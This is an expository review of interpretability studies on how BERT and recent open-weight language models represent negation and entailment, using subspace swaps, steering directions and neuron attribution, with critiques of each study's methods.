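Swapping whole vectors was partly a practical choice. The 36 locations in the MoNLI experiments contain 27,648 separate numbers, and testing each one on every pair of examples would take about 200 billion swaps. Those tests would still miss any variable that depends on two or more numbers together.

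The DAS results suggest that such a search would have found little. In the MoNLI model, the learned directions scored up to 100%, while the sets of single entries closest to them scored 47–51%, about chance. These sets did poorly even though each contained hundreds of entries, as many as the learned subspace had dimensions. A researcher who tested the entries one by one could easily have concluded that BERT represents neither negation nor the words.

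This doesn't discredit the formulas that Mu and Andreas fitted to neurons, because the entries of these vectors aren't neurons in the same sense. The vectors passed between BERT's layers are sums of contributions from many neurons and attention heads, and nothing makes any single entry meaningful. BERT's neurons are inside its feedforward networks, which none of the NLI experiments examined. Arora and colleagues needed far fewer units to explain a language model's behaviour when they measured its neurons before these contributions were summed.

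The swaps do show that a formula for one neuron and a variable in an algorithm are different kinds of claim. A neuron could fit "hyp:not" closely but supply only a small part of the information about negation that the model uses. None of these studies combined the two approaches, but a future study could do so by taking the learned direction for negation, calculating how much each neuron adds to it, and silencing the neurons that add the most.

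## Entailment under negation in general language models

Two studies from 2026 looked inside general language models that were not fine-tuned for NLI. In the first, swapping hidden states showed that two models combine separate pieces of information about negated sentences, such as whether two sentences describe the same event and whether each affirms or negates it. In the second, negation and five other edits each left a recognisable trace in four models, but the experiments didn't show that the models combine those traces with the rest of the sentence pair. Neither study identified any neurons.

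### Matching events and comparing polarities

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) propose that a model computes whether two sentences describe the same event and, if so, whether they have the same polarity. They call the premise an assumption and the hypothesis a claim. Their answers "true", "false" and "unknown" correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

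In symbols, m is 1 if the two sentences have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. The polarities of the assumption, p₁, and the claim, p₂, are +1 for a sentence that affirms an event and −1 for one that negates it. The model then computes:

- relative polarity: ρ = p₁ × p₂
- result: r = m × ρ

The answer is "true" if r is +1, "false" if r is −1 and "unknown" if r is 0. For example:

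| Assumption | Claim | m | p₁ | p₂ | ρ | r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | False |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | True |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceB | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | Unknown |

The polarities differ in both the first and last rows, but in the last row they have no effect because m is 0. Polarity therefore matters only when an assumption matches the claim. If there are several assumptions, the model adds up their results. At most one may match the claim, so the others contribute 0.

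No single neuron can compute polarity agreement from the two polarities alone, so a model that works this way needs at least one intermediate step. But the hypothesis is narrower than the rule that "not" reverses entailment between words. For example, "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers", but the hypothesis predicts "unknown" because the objects differ and m is therefore 0. The experiments test how models compare polarities, not the reversal rule that Geiger and colleagues studied in BERT.

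### Most of the models failed the task

The test sentences combine 50 first names, 16 verbs and placeholders such as "PlaceA" and "ObjectB", with "did not" as the negation. After the sentences, the prompt lists the options T, F and U, and the letter with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Doan and colleagues tried seven open-weight models:

| Model | Same event | Different events | One matching assumption out of three |
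|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

A model that always answered "true" would score 50%, 0% and 50%, and the bottom two models scored almost exactly that. Four of the seven stayed below 60% when the events differed. Larger models may well do better, but Doan and colleagues lacked the computing power to study their internals. They looked inside only Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, so their findings describe two small models chosen because they already behaved as the hypothesis predicts.

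Qwen and Phi did pick out the relevant assumption. Adding or removing a negation in the matching assumption shifted Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in another assumption, and Phi's 15 times as much. The matching is easy, though, since it mostly requires finding the same name, verb and placeholder.

### What a successful swap could carry

Doan and colleagues then looked for m, p₁, p₂ and ρ in the hidden states using distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap between two inputs. Their design avoids two weaknesses of the BERT experiments, because each learned subspace has only 64 dimensions out of several thousand and the test events differ from the training events.

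They also chose sources that distinguish between the variables. Take the pair in the first row of the table above as the base, with the answer "false". The prediction after a swap depends on what the swapped subspace carries:

| Source (assumption → claim) | Source's answer | Assumption's polarity | Claim's polarity | Relative polarity | Only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA → John did not visit PlaceA | False | True | True | False | False |
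| John visited PlaceA → John visited PlaceA | True | True | False | True | True |
| John did not visit PlaceA → John did not visit PlaceA | True | False | True | True | True |

A variable's score is its accuracy on the type of source where it does worst, so a good average can't hide a failure. These are the scores at the best layer, for the last token of the claim and for the position where the model gives its answer:

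| Variable | Phi, end of claim | Qwen, end of claim | Phi, answer | Qwen, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption's polarity | 68.3% | 70.2% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| Claim's polarity | 77.0% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 13.3% |
| Relative polarity | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Match | 88.4% | 90.7% | 68.9% | 62.9% |

The scores above 99% for relative polarity are impressive but not very informative. When the events match, relative polarity always matches the true-or-false answer, which is why the last two columns of the table of sources are identical. Any model that answers correctly must represent its answer somewhere. Because the prompt lists the answer options after the claim, the subspace can't hold a choice between letters at the end of the claim, but it could hold a judgement that the claim is true or false.

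The lower scores for the separate polarities are better evidence of composition. In the first row of the table of sources, the base and the source both have the answer "false", but importing the claim's polarity should produce "true". The model can only produce that answer by combining the imported polarity with the polarity of the base's own assumption. Qwen scored at least 88.1% on every type of source.

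At the end of the claim, the separate polarities scored best in layer 10 of Phi and layers 14 and 16 of Qwen, while relative polarity scored best slightly later, in layer 12 of Phi and layer 18 of Qwen. By the time the model answers, the separate polarities are much harder to swap. Both results are also consistent with the model representing the separate polarities first and then combining them.

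To check that the models depend on these subspaces, Doan and colleagues replaced the subspaces' contents with those from random examples. This lowered accuracy by 35 to 64 percentage points more than doing the same to random subspaces of equal size. However, Makelov and colleagues show that misleading subspaces can also have more than one dimension, and random replacement doesn't rule them out. In their small copying network, random replacement along the misleading direction would also change the output.

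### Switching on a match

Swapping the match provides even clearer evidence of composition:

- Base: "John did not visit PlaceB" → "John visited PlaceA" (unknown)
- Source: "John visited PlaceA" → "John visited PlaceA" (true)

If the swap transfers only the match, the model should now treat the base's two events as the same and, because their polarities differ, answer "false". Neither the base nor the source had that answer, so copying an answer can't explain it. When made at the end of the claim, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 88% of the time in both models. The models must therefore keep some information about polarity even when the events differ, in a form they can use once the swap marks the events as matching.

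A further experiment swapped two variables at once. The base had no matching event. One source supplied a match, and another supplied a relative polarity. The second source had no matching event either, so its own answer was "unknown":

| Model | Predicted answer | Better of the two single swaps | Both swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | False | 0.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-4 Mini | True | 12.5% | 92.3% |
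| Qwen3-8B | False | 0.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | True | 2.8% | 98.5% |

This may not directly confirm that the models combine m with ρ, because another of the paper's results makes it uncertain what the second swap transferred.

### Relative polarity doesn't transfer

If a subspace really stores relative polarity, it should be possible to copy its value from any pair of sentences to any other. Doan and colleagues tested this on bases whose events matched, using sources with and without a match:

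| Source | Same relative polarity as the base: answer should stay | Opposite relative polarity: answer should reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Events match | 85.5–98.4% correct | 99.6–99.9% correct |
| Events don't match | 0.1–13.5% correct | 99.6–99.9% correct |

With a non-matching source, the swap almost always changed the answer, even when the source and base had the same relative polarity. The training may have caused this, because it included non-matching sources only when their relative polarity was the opposite of the base's, so reversing the answer was always correct for them. The learned subspace could therefore fit the training data by reversing the answer whenever the source was non-matching, without encoding relative polarity.

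The same shortcut could explain the success of the double swaps. Switching on a match usually makes the models answer according to the base's own relative polarity. Since this alone almost never gave the predicted answer in the double-swap experiment, the prediction was probably almost always the opposite of what the base's own polarities implied. A second swap that only reversed the answer would then pass the test. Including cases where the base and the second source have the same relative polarity would show whether the second swap does more than reverse the answer.

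Doan and colleagues don't discuss this explanation for the double swaps, but acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish literal multiplication. They also point out that a model doesn't need relative polarity when the events differ, because the answer is "unknown" either way. It might compute ρ only for matching events, or represent it differently for the rest.

The double swap also combines a match with information from a non-matching pair, which may produce a hidden state that no ordinary prompt would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce hidden states measurably different from natural ones. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but an unnatural state can activate a normally unused pathway that happens to give the expected output.

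### Other forms of negation and ordinary sentences

The relative-polarity subspace worked without retraining for "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". When the source used "did not" and the base used another form, at least 98.3% of swaps succeeded. "Failed to" contains no negation word, so the subspace doesn't just detect words like "not". But a true-or-false judgement would also transfer easily between phrasings, so the transfer doesn't rule one out. The separate polarities did worse with "failed to", at 50% to 60% for Phi and 64% to 67% for Qwen.

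The test on more natural sentences used pairs from Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*. They examined 100 MNLI pairs that contained negation and found that ignoring it would leave the label unchanged in 52%. To make negation matter more, they took 500 random MNLI pairs, made three new versions of each by negating the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and labelled these by hand. A RoBERTa trained on MNLI scored 87.9% on ordinary pairs and 66.7% on the new ones.

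Each original and its three negated versions form a group of four. Doan and colleagues used the 155 groups, or 620 examples, in which negating one sentence turns entailment into contradiction and negating both restores it. They used another 101 groups, in which every label is neutral, for comparison. This leaves out about half of the 500. Two of the examples that Hossain and colleagues print show how natural pairs can break the pattern:

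- "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers" (from SNLI). If they aren't working on them, they may or may not be near them, so negating the premise gives neutral instead of contradiction.
- A judge "agreed, but highly discouraged self-representation". Negating "agreed" makes no difference to whether the judge encouraged self-representation.

On the 620 examples, Qwen answered 80.2% correctly and Phi 54.8%. The success of the swaps depended strongly on where they took place:

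| Swap | Position | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the relative polarity | End of claim | 36.9% | 25.9% |
| Reverse the relative polarity | Answer | 65.3% | 83.2% |
| Remove the match | End of claim | 55.2% | 40.7% |
| Remove the match | Answer | 88.9% | 77.9% |
| Add a match | End of claim | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| Add a match | Answer | 65.7% | 63.9% |

The swaps transferred fairly well at the answer but poorly at the end of the claim, which had provided the best evidence of composition in the artificial sentences. The MNLI results are therefore stronger evidence for a general signal for true and false, and another for whether the answer is known, than for the whole procedure. The end of the claim still matters, since removing the relative-polarity subspace there shrank the models' response to polarity by 81% in Phi and 56% in Qwen, compared with less than 3% for a random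 subspace.

The hypothesis also gives the wrong answer for some simple sentences. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the subjects differ, so m is 0 and the predicted answer is "unknown". A model that gets this right must compute something more, such as whether "no one" includes John.

### Finding a subspace for each edit

The second study includes word relations as well as negation. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, asked whether models represent the kind of edit that changes a label, or only the label. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,800 examples, 300 for each of six operations. Each example contains a premise, a hypothesis that follows from it and an edited hypothesis that doesn't:

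| Operation | Illustration of the edit | Intended new label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | hired → did not hire | Contradiction |
| Antonymy | open → closed | Contradiction |
| Quantification | some → no | Contradiction |
| Specification | dog → poodle | Neutral |
| Co-hyponymy (two members of one category) | dog → cat | Neutral |
| Abstraction | dog → animal | Neutral |

The last row is odd because replacing a word with a more general one normally preserves entailment. If a sentence about a dog follows from the premise, the same sentence about an animal usually does too. Claude's instructions were to discard examples that were still entailed, so the edits it kept probably did more than generalize a word. The median length of the hypotheses in this group also rose from 9 to 11 tokens. The results for abstraction may therefore describe a different kind of edit.

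The study used Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 3 4B. For each operation and layer, Aljaafari and colleagues found a subspace in four steps:

1. Run the model on the premise with the original hypothesis, and again with the edited one.
2. Subtract the first hidden state from the second to get the change that the edit causes.
3. Collect the changes for all examples of the operation and subtract their average.
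4. Use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the four directions along which the remaining changes vary most.

Because of step 3, the subspace leaves out whatever all the examples have in common. If "not" shifted every hidden state in exactly the same way, the subspace for negation would contain none of that shift. The subspace describes how negated examples differ from one another, perhaps because of their verbs or sentence structure.

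### Recognising an edit and its label

A simple classifier could identify which of the six operations had caused a change with an accuracy between 84.8% and over 99%, depending on the model and the part of the layer measured, compared with 16.7% by chance. This doesn't necessarily reflect inference, because the edits add different words. In Qwen2.5-3B, one classifier reached 95.9% using only the second of the model's 36 layers, probably too early for the model to have computed how the edit affects the label.

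Another measure, selectivity, compares how strongly an operation's changes register in its own subspace with how strongly other operations' changes register there. A ratio of 1 means no preference. The highest ratios ranged from 1.16 in Phi-3 to 2.07 in Gemma, so the subspaces overlap considerably. Abstraction had the highest average, at 2.13, and negation averaged only 1.03. In several cases, other operations' changes registered more strongly in negation's subspace than negation's own changes did. This may result from subtracting the average, and isn't good evidence that the models lack a distinct representation of negation.

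Three of the operations always produce contradiction and the other three always produce neutral, so the label alone narrows the operation to three. Directions related to the label accounted for 87.8% of the variation in the changes. Aljaafari and colleagues therefore tried to identify the operation among edits with the same label. Accuracy averaged 53.9% for contradiction and 65.5% for neutral, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so the hidden states contain more than the label. These figures are surprisingly low, because a classifier that is 95% accurate with six options should do at least about as well with three of them. The control presumably used less information or a weaker classifier.

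### Steering with the directions

To test whether the directions affect the output, Aljaafari and colleagues added them to the hidden states of unedited pairs. They tried the main SVD direction and the average change, and counted how often the prediction moved to the label that the edit should produce. For the three operations that produce contradiction, these were the rates at the best layer and strength:

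| Operation | Direction added | Phi-3 Mini | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Average change | 96% | 6% | 56% |
| Negation | Main SVD direction | 56% | 0% | 6% |
| Antonymy | Average change | 78% | 100% | 20% |
| Antonymy | Main SVD direction | 74% | 0% | 6% |
| Quantification | Average change | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Quantification | Main SVD direction | 30% | 68% | 12% |

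For negation, the average change worked better in all three models, which makes sense if "not" has largely the same effect across sentences. Across all six operations and both kinds of edit (adding and removing), neither type of direction was reliably better. Steering had almost no effect on Gemma, even though Gemma had the highest selectivity, so a subspace can be distinctive without offering an easy way to control the model. The effects also shrank considerably at lower strengths, so some successes may depend on unnaturally large changes to the hidden state.

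Removing an edit gave different results from adding it. In Qwen2.5-3B, subtracting the average negation change restored the original label in 98% of cases, but adding it worked in only 6%.

Directions for one operation sometimes affected examples of another. The largest effect came from applying the specification direction to antonymy examples, which moved 11.2 percentage points more predictions to the target label than a random direction. Most of the other effects were below 7 points, but these are averages over all layers and all four models, including the unresponsive Gemma. In Qwen2.5-3B, 20 of the 30 combinations exceeded 7 points. Operations with the same label interfered with each other no more than operations with different labels.

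Negation interfered least with other operations, with an average of 1.8 points. This is weak evidence that models keep negation separate, because in two of the three models that responded to steering, its SVD direction had little effect even on negation examples and so couldn't be expected to disrupt other operations.

### Combining information or recognising an edit

Composition requires the effect of a negation to depend on the rest of the sentence pair. Negating the claim should turn "true" into "false" if the assumption is affirmative, but "false" into "true" if the assumption is negative. Doan and colleagues tested both cases, and the same learned subspace usually worked in both. For their artificial sentences, this is good evidence that the models combine the two polarities rather than just attaching a label to the word "not".

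The steering experiments only checked whether adding the negation direction to pairs labelled entailment produced contradiction, so a direction that always favoured contradiction would also succeed. A more revealing test would start with "The company did not hire engineers" as the premise and "The company hired engineers" as the hypothesis. Adding negation to the hypothesis should change the label from contradiction to entailment. If the direction still pushed the model toward contradiction, it would encode that label rather than the operation of negation.

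The experiments by Aljaafari and colleagues show that a hidden state contains information about how an edit changed the hypothesis, beyond the resulting label. They also cover word relations, which the polarity composition hypothesis leaves out. But they don't place a more general or more specific word under "not", as MoNLI does, so neither study tests whether a general language model reverses entailment between words under negation.

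### Why neither study identifies neurons

Doan and colleagues swapped subspaces of the vectors that pass between layers. As in the BERT experiments, a successful swap doesn't show which neurons or attention heads supplied the information. In theory, the individual entries of these vectors shouldn't have any special meaning. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some do stand out, probably because of the training optimiser.

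Aljaafari and colleagues also measured the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts of each layer, but they didn't measure the individual neurons behind these outputs. Selectivity was highest in the feedforward outputs of Phi-3 and Gemma, and in the attention outputs of the two Qwen models. They then estimated which parts contributed most to the final label. For most operations, these were the attention parts in Phi-3 and the feedforward layers in Gemma. A search for the neurons involved in negation may therefore have to start in different parts of different models.

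## Which neurons and attention heads carry negation in language models

Several recent studies trace negation to particular parts of language models, mostly attention heads and in one case neurons. The studies cover question answering, sentence completion and translation, but not entailment, so their results apply to NLI models only by analogy. The results suggest that negation depends on attention heads and neurons together, and that the most important neurons vary with what the sentence negates.

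### Asking for any answer but the right one

For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues built 105,048 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and other versions use "isn't", "never" or "by no means". The questions come from six existing benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images.

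Models often answer Madrid again, even though almost any other answer would be acceptable. Eight models changed their answer under negation for only 28.9% to 62.6% of the questions they had first answered correctly. When they did change it, the new answer was usually of the right kind, such as another city. Models were more likely to repeat the original answer when they were more confident in it. They also gave some substitutes more often than others, and were especially likely to fail when the answer they had to avoid was one of these common substitutes.

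### Ranking neurons and undoing their changes

The main experiments use Gemma 3 12B, and only prompts for which it switched to a suitable alternative. Suppose it answers "Madrid" without the negation and "Paris" with it. Let g be the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Madrid". Each neuron's score on the pair is:

score = (activation with "not" − activation without it) × (change in g per unit of activation)

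If "not" raises a neuron's activation from 2 to 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to g, the score is 0.3. This is an estimate because the effect per unit may change between 2 and 5.

Yoon and colleagues scored 353,280 neurons at the last token of the prompt, all in layers after the one where a general signal for negation has reached that token. Their ranking therefore leaves out any earlier neurons that help recognise the negation. The signal reaches the last token mostly through words such as "the capital of" and hardly at all directly from "not". *How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026) describes a similar route in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models.

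The top 1% of neurons (3,533) had 39.7% of the total positive score, and the top 10% had 75.5%. The score is highly concentrated, but 3,533 neurons is still a lot, and they account for less than half of the total.

To test the ranking, Yoon and colleagues ran the model on new negated prompts and reset the top 256 neurons to the values they have without the negation. They measured how far this moved g back:

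shift = (g with negation − g after the reset) / (g with negation − g without negation)

A shift of 100% would mean that the model's preference was the same as if the negation weren't there. They did the same with the outputs of five attention heads, and repeated the experiment in Gemma 3 4B with neurons and heads chosen for that model. The random sets contain the same number of components from each layer:

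| Reset | Shift, 12B | Random sets, 12B | Original answer returns, 12B | Shift, 4B | Random sets, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% | 43.6% | 22.0% | −0.3% |
| Five heads | 21.4% | 2.1% | 37.4% | 29.5% | 12.0% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% | 56.3% | 36.5% | 12.0% |

Without any reset, the 12B model gave the original answer in 4.6% of cases. Resetting fewer than one in a thousand of the scored neurons can therefore undo about a quarter of the negation's effect, which is often enough to make the model answer "Madrid" again. Resetting the heads as well adds less than resetting them alone, probably because some of the neurons respond to the heads' output. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remains with both reset, so other components must contribute.

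The neurons that Yoon and colleagues describe as promoting favoured alternatives also suppress the original answer. Doubling the changes that negation causes in these neurons lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.26, making that answer nearly 4,000 times less likely. The alternative also became about three times less likely.

The neurons only partly overlap from one kind of question to another. Yoon and colleagues ranked neurons separately for 72 groups of questions, each about one relation, such as capitals or occupations. On average, 21.5% of a group's top 256 neurons (about 55) were also in the overall top 256. Two random selections of that size would share less than one neuron on average. But some groups had as few as eight training pairs, so noise in the rankings may explain part of the difference.

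Within a category, the neurons tend to promote the same substitutes whatever the original answer was. If they promote "Paris" among capitals, this helps the model name a city that is not the capital of Spain, but it hurts when the country is France. A more compositional mechanism would use the original answer to determine what to exclude.

### Building "not Y" or suppressing Y

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare two ways a model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It could call up animals in general and then suppress the amphibians (suppression), or it could first build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words such as "mammal" (construction). They find evidence for both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

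In Llama, information about "not" reaches the word it negates within the first few layers. Attention around layer 14 of 32 then carries information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Blocking attention in those layers sharply lowers accuracy on negated prompts.

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what this attention carries. This method multiplies a component's output by the matrix that normally turns the model's final hidden state into word scores, which shows which words the output makes more or less likely. The attention outputs promoted "solid" for "not a gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean", and they suppressed "European" for "not in Europe".

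Another language model judged whether the ten most promoted words in each of several middle layers included any related to "not Y". In Llama, it found at least one for over 80% of the prompts, and found suppressed words related to Y for just over 30%. Both kinds were most common at layer 14, and Mistral showed a similar trend.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger role. The examples are convincing, but the percentages may exaggerate the difference. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so a list of ten words is more likely to include a word that fits "not in Asia" by chance. The prompt also mentions countries or cities, which could promote "America" without any negation. Running the same test on the affirmative prompts would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report that control.

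There is less evidence from later layers. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the outputs of Llama's feedforward layers into features, and inspected about 50 features for each of 20 prompts. For eight of the prompts, they found a total of 13 interpretable features that promote suitable answers. One promotes "Windows" and ".exe" when the prompt asks for operating systems that aren't open source. These features are directions in a layer's output, so the study doesn't identify individual neurons.

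### A late shortcut

The models often get negated prompts wrong even though they contain this machinery. Zhou and colleagues tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts, counting an answer as correct if its score was higher than that of one wrong alternative. They then forced all attention heads from a chosen layer onward to attend only to the first token and the current one, so that the heads could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt:

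| Model | Affirmative prompts | Negated prompts | Negated prompts, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |

In at least 95% of pairs, the negation shifted the model's preference in the right direction, even though the scores near 50% look like guessing. The shift was too small, and late attention counteracted it by promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a".

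The improvements are somewhat overstated because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured the improvements. About a third of the answers remain wrong, so the shortcut can't be the only problem. Still, the result is the opposite of what Bhaskar and colleagues found in BERT, where removing heads that support a shortcut also removed information the model needed to override it.

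Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures more to the negation mechanism itself. One attention head in Gemma 3 12B normally attends to words such as "Spain" and helps retrieve the original answer. Its attention to those words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when negation succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when negation failed. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons stopped the model from repeating its answer in about 41% of the failures, so the changes had been in the right direction but too small. Both explanations could be correct, since a head that keeps retrieving the original answer is a kind of shortcut.

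### GPT-2 and a larger model

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, report that a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small have the strongest influence on its response to negation. Their score is a word's log-probability after an affirmative sentence opening minus its log-probability after the negated version. They count a positive score as a failure, which is odd because "Paris" should become less likely when "The capital of France is" gains a "not". Switching off the heads raised the score on their own sentences. They interpret this as weaker sensitivity to negation, but it could equally mean a stronger response. On a separate set of 360 pairs, switching off the heads lowered the score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. The results therefore suggest which heads in GPT-2 to study further, but not what those heads do, and the study didn't trace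 any neurons.

Tariq, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Small scored close to chance on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present. They then studied Gemma 2 27B, a model about 200 times larger, using made-up words so that it couldn't answer from known facts. A small set of sparse autoencoder features in layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing them could reverse the model's logical state. This is better evidence of a general representation of negation than a feature that only detects "not" would be. But the two models differ in much more than size, so comparing them doesn't establish the scale at which such features appear.

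### A shared signal and content-specific neurons

Whether negation looks concentrated in a few heads or neurons depends on the task. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied instructions such as "do not mention X", which can make a model more likely to mention X. Of more than 1,000 attention heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of this effect, some by suppressing the forbidden word and others by amplifying it. Arora and colleagues needed only on the order of 100 neurons to control whether a model's verb agreed with its subject. In Yoon and colleagues' work on Gemma, 256 neurons accounted for only a quarter of negation's effect. This comparison may make negation look less concentrated than it is, because Yoon and colleagues used one set of neurons for many kinds of questions and changed them only at the last token.

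The signal that something is negated seems to depend much less on what is negated. In Gemma 3 12B, negation shifts the hidden state at the end of the prompt in a similar direction across questions. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found a similar pattern in six models translating sentences. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of affirmative and negated sentences, then added or subtracted this average while the model translated other sentences. A direction taken from English sentences added a negation to 48–100% of translations and removed one from 77–99%, depending on the model and source language. In each of three models, a single sparse autoencoder feature was also enough to control negation.

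Adding one feature changes many entries of the hidden state at once, so a single direction for negation doesn't imply a single "not" neuron. Translation is also an easier test of composition, because the model only has to reproduce the negation in another language. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", it has to work out what else would fit. This may be why one direction is enough in translation, while the neurons involved in new answers vary with the question.

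Applying negation to the right part of a sentence is harder still. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J 6B and Qwen3 4B ten worked examples of a task, extracted a vector from the models' activations and added it back when the prompt had no examples. They tested only sentences that the models had answered correctly with the examples. Vectors for finding the negation word worked in about 80–90% of cases at the best layers, but vectors for finding the words it applies to worked in at most 50%. The second task often requires a longer answer, which may explain part of the gap, but the models seem to have a more reusable representation of the negation word than of its scope.

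The neuron experiments don't test whether one negation can reverse another. In the prompts Yoon and colleagues used, "not" always means that the model should avoid its original answer, so neurons that push the model away from that answer are enough to answer correctly. NLI requires more, because the effect of a negated hypothesis on the label depends on whether the premise is negated too.
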